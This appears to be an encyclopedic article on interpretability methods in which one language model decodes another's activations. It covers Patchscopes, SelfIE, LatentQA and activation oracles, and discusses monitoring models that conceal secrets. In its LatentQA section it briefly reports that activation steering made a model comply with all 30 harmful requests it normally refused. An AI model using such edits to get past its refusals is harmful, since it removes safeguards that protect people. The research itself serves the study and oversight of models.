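# Language models as decoders of another model's activations

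## What it means for one model to read another's activations

Activation verbalization is a family of methods in AI interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained neural networks. A researcher runs a language model on some text, copies some of the vectors of numbers it computes, called activations, and feeds them to a second language model, which describes their contents in ordinary words. The first model is called the target model, and the second is called the decoder (papers also call it a verbalizer, interpreter or oracle). In most published work, the two are copies of the same model. Most of the methods date from 2024 or later.

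A researcher can ask a decoder a question in English about another model's activations and get an answer in English. But the decoder is also a language model, so it has knowledge from its own training, can reason, and produces fluent answers whether or not the activations support them.

### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in a table that assigns every token a vector, its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the vector $h$ at layer $\ell$ is

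$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling steps. Attn is the attention block, the part of the layer that moves information between positions: the vector at one token picks up material from the vectors at earlier tokens, never from later ones. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward block. It works on each position separately, and much of a model's factual recall seems to happen there. Because every step is an addition, the vector at any layer is a running total, the original embedding plus whatever the layers so far have written into it. After the last layer a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

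An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one token position. In the sentence "My name is Maria Silva", if "Silva" is a single token, the vector at its position depends only on that token before the first layer. Attention can then add that "Maria" came just before it and that somebody is introducing herself. If the model's training included facts about a person of that name, the feed-forward blocks can add some of those as well. By the middle layers, the vector may therefore hold information that appears nowhere in the sentence. Activations are worth reading because of this added information.

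Printing an activation is easy, and it tells the researcher almost nothing. It is a list of numbers, a few thousand of them in a model with eight billion parameters, and the individual numbers have no meaning that anyone can look up. Part of the reason is geometric. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, illustrate it with a toy network that multiplies its input $x$ by two matrices in a row. For any rotation $O$,

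$$xW_1W_2 = (xW_1O)(O^{-1}W_2).$$

The intermediate numbers on the right differ from those on the left, but the output is the same. Different numbers could similarly represent the running total inside a transformer without changing its output, so there is no reason to expect a concept such as "pizza" to correspond to a single coordinate, such as number 1,207. If the concept has a location at all, it is probably a direction that combines many coordinates.

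The hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks are an exception, because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately and so gives each axis its own role. Even there, a single unit often responds to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share axes. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, since units with several meanings can also occur in networks that have more dimensions than they need.

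### Two simpler tools, and what a decoder changes

Researchers were already reading activations before they tried using language models to do it. The logit lens multiplies an activation from an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last: $\text{logits}_\ell = W_U h_\ell$. This produces a ranking of single tokens, and comparing the rankings across layers shows how a prediction develops. The method is less reliable at layers where the activations are not yet in the format that the unembedding matrix normally receives.

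A linear probe is a small classifier, $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, trained on labelled activations $h$ to detect one property chosen in advance, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy means the property can be recovered from the activation, though the target model may never use it.

Some tools for reading activations return only a ranked list of tokens, and a probe returns only a label, but a decoder writes sentences. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) presents this as the main advantage, since free description replaces predefined labels or a search for individual features. The researcher inserts the activation into the decoder's computation at a placeholder token, a step known as injection, and types a question next to it. The researcher can ask the same decoder "Is this a positive sentiment?" and "What is this person's favorite food?" without retraining it. The question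 can also be open-ended, such as "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" This is useful when nobody knows beforehand what to look for, a situation in which a probe doesn't help.

A language model decoder is more complex than the logit lens or a linear probe. The logit lens is one matrix multiplication. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property amounts to one direction in the activation space, which a researcher can remove from the target model's activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes. A decoder uses a second neural network, just as opaque as the target, to turn the injected vector into an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained decoders of this kind in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They describe the result as "black-box interpretability" and accept that it exposes no mechanism. They also found that their decoders often guessed wrong, and answered even when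 confidence was low, because they had not been trained to express doubt.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a property that is encoded in an activation from one that is merely computable from it. A powerful enough probe can compute the property itself, so researchers tend to keep probes linear. They also compare them with probes trained on random labels, which show how well a probe can do without any real signal. The concern is greater for a decoder with billions of parameters, which can compute far more than a linear probe can.

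### Maria Silva's favourite food

The problem is easiest to see when the right answer is known. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, created PersonaQA, a dataset about invented people, for this purpose. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version with 100 personas, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. For example, Maria Silva's favourite food might be pizza and her favourite board game might be mancala. The team generated 500 biographies and interviews for each persona and trained several target models on them until the models correctly answered more than 80% of open questions about the personas.

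In the test, the target is given only the sentence "My name is Maria Silva". The researcher collects its activations over that sentence, injects them into a decoder that has never seen the biographies, and asks for this person's favourite food. If the decoder answers "pizza", the word could have come from any of five sources, so the answer does not by itself show that the decoder read the fact out of the target.

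1. The target retrieved the fact. While it processed the name, its layers wrote something into the vectors that stands for pizza, and the decoder put that into words.

2. The prompt contained it. A five-word introduction rules this out, which is why the test uses one. Had the target read a longer text in which Maria Silva orders her usual pizza, the decoder could have reconstructed the text from the activations and answered from that, like anyone with a copy of the page. The literature calls this text inversion.

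3. The decoder knew it, or guessed from the name. In the first version of PersonaQA the attributes fitted the names: Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked biryani and cricket. A decoder that recovers nothing except the name can do fairly well on such people. Shuffling the attributes among the personas, as Li and colleagues did in a second version, breaks the link. It does not stop a decoder from betting on whatever is popular, and pizza is a good bet for almost anybody.

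4. The decoder inferred it from something else in the activations. Imagine that the target had retrieved only Maria Silva's country, and that the country was Italy. The decoder could go from Italy to pizza by itself. Here the activations did supply real information about what the target had learned, but the step to pizza was the decoder's, and the target may never have taken it.

5. The decoder invented it and was lucky. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes decoders adding plausible details that the activation does not support, and names the decoder's own expectations about language as one possible cause. Some of those details will happen to be true. Scoring rules can help luck along: one method that Li and colleagues tested gives a separate answer for each layer of the decoder, and the customary scoring counts a success if any of them is right. They suspect that this accounts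 for some of its hits on favourite sports and board games, where there are few plausible answers to choose from.

A guess from the name uses some information in the activations, while a pure invention uses none. The two can be hard to tell apart because the wording of the answer rarely shows which it is.

The answer "pizza" is a report of what the target holds only if the target retrieved the fact. Training on the biographies changed the target's weights, but the activations are what the target computes from those weights for one sentence, and "My name is Maria Silva" has nothing to do with food. The fact can therefore be in the weights without appearing in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues found a hint of this when they turned their open questions into yes-or-no questions such as "Is Maria Silva's favorite sport hockey?", and the same targets that had scored above 80% fell to about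 55%, close to chance. They suggest that the persona facts may not be robustly represented in the activations. If so, a decoder that fails to find "pizza" is not necessarily a bad decoder.

Researchers hope to get privileged information from a decoder, which Li and colleagues define as information that someone can reach by inspecting a model's internal states but not through black-box access such as prompting. Maria Silva's pizza hardly qualifies, because the target will usually name it when asked. Her example stands in for cases that matter more, such as a model trained to conceal something, and it is useful because the researcher wrote her biography and can check the answer. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) states the general point by taking the set of accounts that the activations support and subtracting those that the input already supports. The remaining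 accounts are the only ones on which a monitor with access to the activations can outperform one that reads the transcript.

A correct answer does not show that a decoder has reached that remainder, because all five routes end in the same string and the usual tests score that string. Karvonen and colleagues check whether the true attribute occurs in the output, and Li and colleagues check whether it occurs in the first twenty tokens. Such tests can also mark a faithful answer wrong. If the target has learned the biography badly and its activations hold "sushi" instead of the true attribute, a perfectly faithful decoder will answer "sushi".

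To tell the routes apart, an experimenter has to vary either the text the target reads, the knowledge in the decoder's weights, or the target's training, and hold the other two constant. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a case where only the target's training varied. The same text led to three different answers when it passed through three differently trained targets, and recovery of the text cannot explain that difference. Outside the laboratory, there is usually no biography to check an answer against, so an auditor who sees the word "pizza" has to judge it by what is known about how that decoder tends to reach its answers.

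## Decoding without training: Patchscopes and SelfIE

The simplest decoder is an ordinary language model that has not been trained on activations, so any ability to read them must come from its training on text. A researcher injects an activation into a suitable prompt and lets the model continue the text. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) and *SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) proposed this method at about the same time.

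### The Patchscopes formalism

Patchscopes is a general scheme with settings to fill in. Suppose a model $M$ reads a source prompt $S$, and the researcher wants to know what is in $h_i^\ell$, the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$. A model $M^*$, which may be the same one, reads a different prompt $T$. When this second run gets to layer $\ell^*$, the researcher overwrites the vector at position $i^*$,

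$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^\ell),$$

and the run continues from there. The mapping $f$ can be the identity function, which leaves the vector alone, or it can translate between two models whose vectors have different numbers of coordinates. The four items $(S, i, M, \ell)$ pick out the activation, and the five items $(T, i^*, f, M^*, \ell^*)$ fix how to read it. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call $M^*$ the target model. This is confusing next to later papers, where the target is $M$, the model under study, and $M^*$ is the decoder.

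Patchscopes illustrates the method by decoding the activation at the word "CEO". The model reads a text containing the word, and the researcher saves the vector at that position from, say, layer 15. The same model is then given a prompt of copying examples, "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", which the paper calls a token-identity prompt. The researcher replaces the layer-15 vector at the question mark with the saved one. The remaining layers process it alongside the examples, and the model predicts the next token. The second prompt has nothing to do with chief executives, so if the output does, the saved vector must have caused it.

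To get a longer answer, the researcher changes only the prompt $T$. An entity-description prompt gives three examples in the form "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor" and ends with "x" alone. The saved activation, this time from the last token of a person's name, replaces the vector at "x", and the model writes a description one token at a time.

The logit lens is also a Patchscope, one in which the decoder is the same model, $f$ is the identity, and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. No attention block comes after that layer, so $T$ cannot affect the result. The model applies only the unembedding and the softmax to the patched vector, as in the logit lens.

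A refinement called the tuned lens uses the same settings, except that $f$ is an affine mapping (a matrix plus a constant vector) fitted separately for each layer.

Moving the vector out of its original context guarantees that nothing else from $S$ can leak into the answer, but the later layers can still add information that wasn't in the vector. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that information can be decoded from the vector with the help of those layers, and this limit matters when interpreting their experiments.

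### Next tokens, attributes and names

One experiment tested how early in a model's layers a decoder can recover the token the model finally predicts. It used 2,000 passages from the Pile, a large text collection, and covered LLaMA2 and Vicuna (both 13 billion parameters), Pythia (12 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). From layer 10 upwards, the token-identity prompt matched the final prediction more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens on all four models, with gains of up to 98% around layers 18 to 22. Below layer 10, every method did badly, though the tuned lens did slightly better than the others.

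The paper's appendix points out that the comparison is uneven in one respect. A vector that enters layer 18 of a 40-layer model goes through 22 more layers before the unembedding, while the two lenses skip all of them. The result shows that the rest of the network can get from the vector to the prediction without the source prompt, but not that the vector at layer 18 already contained the prediction.

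A second experiment set Patchscopes against linear probes at extracting facts. GPT-J read a sentence mentioning the United States, and the researchers patched the activation at "States" into the prompt "The largest city in x". They counted a success if "New York City" turned up in the next 20 tokens at any decoder layer, a generous rule that Li and colleagues later questioned. Across twelve kinds of fact and 1,453 examples, the Patchscope did significantly better than the probe on six and significantly worse on one, naming the general category of an object (54.8% against 65.6%). Some of the gaps were very large:

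| Fact to extract | Probe | Patchscope |
|---|---|---|
| Outside colour of a fruit | 35.5% | 71.0% |
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Typical food of a country | 5.1% | 63.8% |
| Chief executive of a company | 5.0% | 47.8% |

The largest gaps probably reflect the probe's limits more than the content of the activations. Half of the twelve tasks had fewer than 40 examples, and a probe can only name answers that occurred in its training set, so it does badly when nearly every company has a different chief executive. GPT-J did not have this limit. The researchers had kept only facts that it could state when prompted normally, so the activation at "States" only needed to convey "United States", and the decoder could supply New York City from its own weights. The experiment shows that the activation identifies its subject well enough for the model to answer questions about it, but not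 that the activation contains the answer. According to the paper's appendix, a success means only that the model's computation can extract the attribute from the activation without the original context, and the attribute need not be explicitly encoded there.

The experiment on names is more revealing, because the interesting part is how the readings change from layer to layer. Vicuna 13B read "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the team patched the activation at the last token into the entity-description prompt, one layer at a time:

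| Layer | What the decoder wrote |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales" |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" |

In the earliest layers, the vector represents only Wales. As attention brings in the earlier words, the description widens to the title and then to the person. The logit lens shows almost nothing intelligible at these layers, and a researcher training a probe would have to guess in advance that "Country in Europe" was a stage worth checking for.

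The team repeated the test on the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in PopQA, a question-answering dataset, and scored the descriptions by their word overlap with Wikipedia's. Overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, and it was much lower for the least popular subjects. Individual readings from early layers can mislead. When Vicuna read "Paris Hilton", the last token was "ton". Given that token's layer-1 vector, the decoder wrote "y: a type of pasta", apparently completing the fragment as some spelling of "rigatoni". Nothing suggests that Vicuna had computed anything about pasta.

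### SelfIE

Chat models can summarize or repeat a message on request. Chen and colleagues used this ability in SelfIE, putting an activation where the message would normally go. They worked mainly with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers.

1. Run the model on the text of interest and save the activation at the chosen layer and position.
2. Write an interpretation prompt in which the user's message is only a placeholder, five times over, and the assistant's reply already begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:".
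3. Run the same model on this prompt, and at layer 3 overwrite the vectors at all five placeholders with the saved activation.
4. Let the model finish the reply, repeating the replacement for every new token.

In Patchscopes terms, $f$ is the identity and $\ell^*$ stays at 3 wherever the activation came from.

Chen and colleagues noticed that the decoder tends to keep writing after it has said what the vector contains. Suppose it produces "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have held the whole statement, or only the mountain, with the tourists following out of habit. To separate the two, they give each word $t_i$ of the interpretation a relevancy score,

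$$\text{score}_i = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}),$$

where $I$ is the interpretation prompt, $t_{<i}$ the words so far and $h$ the injected activation. The score is the amount by which the injection raises the probability of that word. If "tourist" is just as likely with the plain placeholder in position, given the words before it, then the activation had little to do with it.

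This catches some padding, but both low and high scores can mislead. After "Mount", the word "Everest" is fairly likely anyway, so it can score low even if the activation clearly stood for Everest. A high score shows only that the vector caused the word, not that the word is accurate. The pasta reading above would presumably score well, since the fragment "ton" did cause it.

To check the interpretations against known answers, Chen and colleagues used TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. They gave the model a description of a room and a few actions, such as closing a wooden door. They then took the activation at the last mention of the door and asked the decoder to choose between "open" and "closed". Across 3,400 such cases, the decoder was right 60% to 80% of the time, with higher accuracy for activations from later layers. This is about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100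 labelled examples. However, chance on this task is 50%, and choosing between two words is much easier than writing the free-form summaries SelfIE is meant to produce.

The paper's more striking readings can't be checked against known answers. In one, LLaMA answers a physics question about syrup, and the interpretations go from "glittery" in early layers to thickness and then viscosity. The sequence is plausible, but it would still be plausible if the decoder had made part of it up.

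An editing experiment indirectly supports the interpretations. Chen and colleagues prompted the model to value humans above aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. They then adjusted the weights of layer 6 so that it produced a vector whose interpretation was about equality. After this edit, the model valued humans and aliens equally in 96 of the 100 scenarios. When they chose the vectors for the edit at random, it did so in 1. So, at least in this case, the interpretations helped them find vectors that influence behaviour in the direction the words suggest.

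### Why an untrained model can read a vector

In the most favourable setting, the decoder is a copy of the target and the activation goes back into the layer it came from. The next layer then receives the kind of vector it normally receives, in the same coordinates, and only the neighbouring tokens have changed. If the vector at "Wales" normally leads later layers to produce text about Wales, it can do the same when placed at the end of a list of descriptions.

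SelfIE moves activations between layers, so it also assumes that layer 4, for example, can use a vector from layer 40. Every layer reads from and adds to the same running total, called the residual stream, so what layer 10 added is often still present at layer 40. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that this shared space gives the layers a unified representation.

The decoder also has to do what the prompt asks. Prompts made of examples work on models without chat training, because such models continue patterns. Prompts that give instructions require a model that follows them, and the smaller LLaMA-2 chat models often did not. The 7-billion-parameter version gave neither of the two possible answers in 27% of the TextWorld cases, compared with 4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. When Chen and colleagues excluded those cases, the small models were about as accurate as the large one.

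### Where it breaks

These methods give the decoder inputs unlike those it saw in training, where a placeholder's vector never changed abruptly partway through the layers. Barez and colleagues consider this the main limitation of Patchscopes, because the decoder can distort or lose some of the information in the vector when the input is unfamiliar.

One difficulty is choosing the layers, since a setting that suits one question can be wrong for another. In the attribute experiment, extraction worked best when the source and decoder layers were both in the early to middle part of the network, and it declined for activations from late layers. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that late vectors have shifted towards predicting the next token. The late activation at "States" would then be largely about whichever word follows in that sentence, and a decoder that receives it in an early layer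 may describe that word instead of the country. In the SelfIE results, by contrast, accuracy on TextWorld rose with the depth of the source layer while the decoder layer stayed at 3. The tasks differ, however, because in TextWorld the target needs several layers to connect a door with its state, and the prompt spelled out both possible answers.

Inserting the vector too late also causes failures. SelfIE was generally more accurate with insertion before layer 20, probably because later insertion leaves too few layers for the information to travel from the placeholder to the end of the reply. Patchscopes describes a related problem, placeholder contamination. Below layer $\ell^*$ the placeholder is still an ordinary "x", and every token the decoder writes can attend to that "x" in the early layers. For "Paris Hilton", the decoder gave the hotel company at layer 4, "Socialite and television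 personality" at layers 5 and 6, and "Placeholder for a variable or concept" at layer 7. Contamination may explain why the descriptions of names got worse after layer 5. If so, the decline comes from the decoding method, and the target's activations did not become less informative.

The strength, or length, of the injected vector also matters. *Self-explaining SAE features* applied the same technique to directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which break activations down into a large set of directions, each ideally standing for one concept. These directions have no natural length, so the researcher has to choose one. As Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, most directions worked only within a narrow range of lengths, and the range varied from one direction to the next. Outside that range, the decoder writes fluent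 descriptions that have nothing to do with the vector, so the failure is easy to miss.

Pepper and colleagues give an example, which they say they cherry-picked, of a direction in Llama-3.3-70B that responds to event-handling code. The untrained decoder described it as "a small hill or mound of earth" at strength 1, as a device that detects and reports events at strength 2, and as a formal meeting at strength 3. A researcher who tried only one strength would have had no reason to doubt the description.

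Vectors that are not running totals cause similar difficulty. According to *Superscopes* (2025), untrained methods rarely succeed on the output of a single feed-forward block, which is only what that block adds to the total, so the paper amplifies the output before patching it. Readings from shallow layers are also noisy and can by chance contain the name a researcher is looking for. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which still uses Patchscopes as its main tool, repeats every reading three times and reports results with and without a filter for spurious matches.

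Two models may not share coordinates, so using one to decode the other's activations requires a mapping between them. Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B also use vectors of different sizes. Ghandeharioun and colleagues fitted affine mappings between such pairs. With these mappings, the larger model recovered the smaller one's next-token prediction with a precision of up to 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. Vicuna 13B also described names from the 7B model's activations better than the 7B model did itself. In the Pythia family, a larger decoder did not improve descriptions of names, which the smaller model was already better at describing. Both models in each pair came from the same family, and the paper left mappings between families to future work.

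### Comparisons with trained decoders

The Patchscopes and SelfIE experiments date from 2024 and used models available then. Later papers mostly use untrained decoding as a baseline, and it usually performs much worse than the methods they test.

Pepper and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison because they left the language model frozen and trained only the mapping $f$. The simplest form of this mapping is $f(h) = \alpha h + b$, where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength and $b$ is a constant vector. Karvonen and colleagues instead trained the decoder, and used Patchscopes to show what it could do before training.

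| Test | Untrained | Trained | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the Wikipedia topic of an activation (Llama-3.1-8B) | 1.3% | 93.7% | Pepper and colleagues |
| Find the unstated middle step of a two-step question (Llama-3.1-8B) | 56.4% | 91.0% | Pepper and colleagues |
| Describe an SAE direction so that matching text activates it (Llama-3.3-70B) | 48.1% | 69.7% | Pepper and colleagues |
| Name an invented person's attribute (open-weight models) | about 5% | about 14% | Karvonen and colleagues |

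These baselines put untrained decoding at somewhat of a disadvantage. For the topic test, Pepper and colleagues took vectors from layer 19, subtracted the average activation, and injected the result before the first layer. SelfIE instead injects unaltered activations at layer 3, and Patchscopes often injects at the same layer it reads from. Karvonen and colleagues also found that untrained models scored close to chance on seven yes-or-no classification tasks, but they suspect this is due more to the prompt format than to any basic inability.

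The 56.4%, on the other hand, overstates how reliable the untrained decoder is. The test asked, for example, whether "Plato" ever came up while the model completed "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of", and it counted a success at any layer and any token, with ten attempts at each. On questions where both versions succeeded at least once, the name appeared in 0.38% of the untrained decoder's outputs and 4.26% of the trained version's. Many of those attempts used activations from which no decoder could have read the name, but a single untrained reading is still unlikely to be right. The SAE test is the most favorable of the four to the untrained decoder, which came close to the 50.0% scored by the standard labels. Another language model had written those labels after looking at examples.

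The most informative result is how little training was needed. On SAE directions, the constant vector $b$ alone accounted for about 85% of the improvement in the training objective. It is the same for every activation, so it cannot carry information about any particular one. It partly supplies format, since the decoder writes generic descriptions in the style of the training labels when given a zero vector. But format can't explain why the simple mapping, with its one strength and one constant, reached 79.4% on the topic test, which requires telling thousands of topics apart. The topic must already have been in the activations, and the frozen model could name it once the vector was in a usable form. An untrained decoder's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacks it.

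Scale alone does not solve the problem. On Qwen-2.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the untrained method put the right topic among its 100 nearest matches less than 2% of the time at every size, while the trained mapping improved steadily with scale. Trained decoders still require choices about which activations to inject and how. Karvonen and colleagues rescale every injected vector to match the length of the one already at the placeholder, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improving trained decoders by injecting activations more strongly and from several layers at once.

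## Training a decoder to answer questions: LatentQA and activation oracles

A researcher can train a language model to read activations instead of adjusting the vector until a frozen model can read it. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt describe their decoder in *LatentQA* (2026, first posted in 2024) as the first attempt at this. They adapted the training method used for models that answer questions about pictures, which learn from images paired with questions and answers, by replacing the images with activations. They call the task of answering open-ended questions about activations LatentQA and the training method Latent Interpretation Tuning.

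The analogy is imperfect because anyone can caption a photograph by looking at it, but nobody can do that with an activation. Pan and colleagues therefore had to create situations in which they could work out a suitable answer without looking at the activations.

### Making questions with known answers

LatentQA tells the target model how to behave and then asks the decoder about that behaviour. An ordinary prompt such as "What color is the sky?" produces a reply in the model's default style, which leaves little to ask about. So each training example begins with a control, which is an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate". The control is followed by a stimulus, which is an ordinary user message, and a completion, such as "It be blue, matey". The question could be "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate".

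OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote most of this material, in three steps.

1. Starting from a short handwritten list, it brainstormed thousands of controls. Some set a goal, some set a persona, and some supply information for the target to use.
2. It expanded each control into a short dialogue.
3. It wrote question-answer pairs about the dialogue. Some ask what the instruction was, and others ask what follows from it.

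The result was 16,732 examples: 4,670 on goals, 3,359 on personas and 8,703 on supplied information.

The instructions to o1-preview are meant to keep the user's message from hinting at the goal. For the goal "ask a question that creates a paradox", they include a bad example in which the user mentions a fascination with brain teasers, and a corrected version in which the user only asks for interesting thoughts. The questions must not mention the goal either, and their wording alone should not reveal the answer. Without these rules, a decoder could learn to answer well while ignoring the activations.

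The target reads the control and the stimulus, and in some examples the completion too. The researchers then choose which of its activations to pass to the decoder. For one control, which asks for "a brief sense of triumphant hubris", the three versions are:

| Activations the decoder receives | Question | Answer, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Control only | How does the assistant craft its responses? | With brief touches of self-assured victory |
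| Stimulus only | How will it talk about past difficulties? | As if overcoming them had been easy |
| Stimulus and completion | What should it add to a talk about realistic expectations? | That others may need them, but it does not |

In the last two versions, the researchers withhold the activations at the control tokens from the decoder. The vector at the word "pirate" still contains that word's embedding, so a decoder that received it could read off the word. The target still reads the control, and attention carries some information about it into the vectors at "What color is the sky?", where the decoder has to find it. Early decoders trained on a simpler dataset often failed to generalize, and Pan and colleagues list this masking as one of three design choices that mattered for generalization.

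### What the labels describe

o1-preview read a dialogue and wrote answers based on what the instruction implied. It never saw an activation, though the answers look like captions for activations. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

The label can differ from what is going on in the target. One reason is that the target may not follow the instruction. Pan and colleagues noticed that a plain "Imagine you are" was not always enough, so they made the instruction more emphatic and had a more capable model write the completion. Using a more capable model makes the dialogue fit its label, but the target is then reading another model's text, which it might not have written itself.

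Many labels also describe what the target should do. OpenAI's o1-preview was instructed to write questions about how the model should behave, given its goal. In the hubris example, the full answer is that the model "should recount" its past difficulties with superiority and ease. That answer is based on the instruction, whether or not an eight-billion-parameter target would succeed, so a target that only partly follows the control gets the same label as one that follows it perfectly.

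The labels, which another model writes, therefore describe the prompt rather than the target's measured state. They are a sensible proxy for that state because chat models usually follow instructions, and a target can only follow an instruction if some information about it reaches the later positions. But the pipeline has no step that samples the target's own reply and corrects the label if they disagree.

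### Fine-tuning and the choice of layers

The decoder starts as a copy of the target. A typical injection is about 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, followed by the question. Training minimizes the usual language-modelling loss, but only on the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \mathrm{Act}, q, a_{<t}),$$

where $\mathrm{Act}$ stands for the injected activations, $q$ for the question, $a_t$ for the $t$-th token of the answer and $\theta$ for the decoder's trainable weights. Those weights belong to a LoRA adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's own, which stay frozen. The loss is low when the decoder gives the reference answer a high probability.

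To choose which layers to read from and write to, Pan and colleagues trained a decoder for each of 25 combinations on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared losses on new examples. The best combination, with a loss of 1.013, reads activations from layer 15, near the middle of the network, and writes them to layer 0. Writing the same activations to layer 30 raised the loss to 1.269, presumably because so few layers remained to process them. Training can adapt the decoder to vectors moved from layer 15 to layer 0, which an untrained decoder would handle poorly.

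Reading from layer 0 gave a loss of 1.165, only about 15% above the best value, even though the vectors at that depth hold little beyond the tokens themselves. Part of the loss depends on predictable wording, which needs no activations. Another part comes from examples that show the control, where the tokens are enough. So the loss is a rather crude measure of how much the decoder learns about the target's later computation.

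### What the LatentQA decoder could do

In the main test, the decoder must identify a hidden persona. The target's system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells it to pretend to be a famous person or character, and a user then sends it an unrelated request. The decoder receives only the activations over the user's message and answers questions such as "What is the assistant's most famous discovery?" GPT-4 uses these answers to pick a name from a list of 25. An easy list mixes fictional characters, politicians and scientists, and a hard list contains only scientists. None of the personas appeared in the decoder's training.

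For comparison, the researchers gave GPT-4 the conversation itself, including the assistant's reply, but not the system prompt. The decoder did better by 2.7 percentage points on the easy list and 18.7 on the hard one, and it beat SelfIE by more than 75 points on both. The size of the models mattered a great deal:

| Size of target and decoder | Easy list | Hard list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 30% | 12% |
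| 3 billion | 96% | 88% |
| 8 billion | 100% | 92% |

Both models grew together, so the table cannot show whether larger targets have more readable activations or larger decoders are better readers.

Pan and colleagues illustrate the result with a target whose system prompt tells it to be Claude Shannon. Its replies hint at codebreaking, which fits Alan Turing just as well, but the decoder gives details that point to Shannon. The experiment shows that the activations over the user's message retain the name, or something close to it. Pan and colleagues present this as information that the inputs cannot reveal, which is true only if the system prompt doesn't count as an input. The target had read Shannon's name there a few tokens earlier, and anyone with the full transcript could have read it too, so the decoder's ability amounts to recovering text that GPT-4 was not allowed to see.

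A second test repeats the attribute experiment from *Patchscopes*, in which the target reads a phrase about, say, a country and the decoder names its currency. These are the average accuracies over the first 15 layers:

| Fact | Linear probe | Patchscopes | LatentQA decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 17.7% | 24.3% | 86.9% |
| Country of a food | 5.1% | 36.2% | 68.9% |
| Position of an athlete | 75.9% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
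| Sport of an athlete | 53.8% | 28.9% | 90.4% |
| Company behind a product | 58.9% | 28.0% | 71.5% |
| Constellation of a star | 17.5% | 24.6% | 39.2% |

The comparison with Patchscopes is fair enough, since both decoders read the same model. The comparison with the probe is unfair because Pan and colleagues took the probe figures directly from the *Patchscopes* paper, which measured them on an older model, GPT-J. Training still produces a large gain over Patchscopes, but the source of that gain is ambiguous. Because the training data contained no questions of this kind, Pan and colleagues credit the decoder with "leveraging its language prior" to answer. As with Patchscopes, the decoder may be supplying the currency from its own knowledge rather than reading it from the activations.

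Researchers can also use the trained decoder to change the target model's behavior. They write down a question and the answer they want, such as "How will the model speak?" and "Like a pirate". They then compute how the target's activations would have to change for the decoder to give that answer, and use the resulting gradient to adjust the target's weights. Pan and colleagues used this method to make Llama less biased, measured on pairs of sentences that differ only in a stereotype. The share of pairs in which the model assigned the stereotyped sentence a higher probability fell from 64.3% to 60.9%, compared with 61.7% for the best conventional training method. They also made the model bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations and comply with all 30 harmful requests in a set that it otherwise refused.

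LatentQA cites these edits and the reading scores as reasons to trust the decoder, but concedes that the decoder may hallucinate because there is no ground truth for activations. The edits are the better argument. If changing the activations towards the answer "like a pirate" makes the target talk like a pirate, the decoder must be responding to something the target uses. But the edits involve a few broad traits, and a decoder that is right about "pirate" can still invent the details of its next answer. High reading scores show that the decoder isn't inventing everything, but they don't show where its correct answers come from.

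### From one kind of question to many

Other trained decoders of this period were also specialized. In *Meta-Models* (2024), Costarelli, Allen and Field trained a model to interpret activations, including those of other target models. In 2025, Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce published a decoder that describes what a model has inferred about its user. Karvonen and colleagues object that researchers trained each of the earlier decoders on a narrow task and then tested it on similar material, such as user attributes it had not seen before.

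Activation oracles are an attempt at a general-purpose decoder. The researchers trained them for Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5. They train each oracle only on activations from the ordinary chat model, then use it unchanged on fine-tuned versions of that model, including versions that have learned facts about invented people or secrets they do not reveal.

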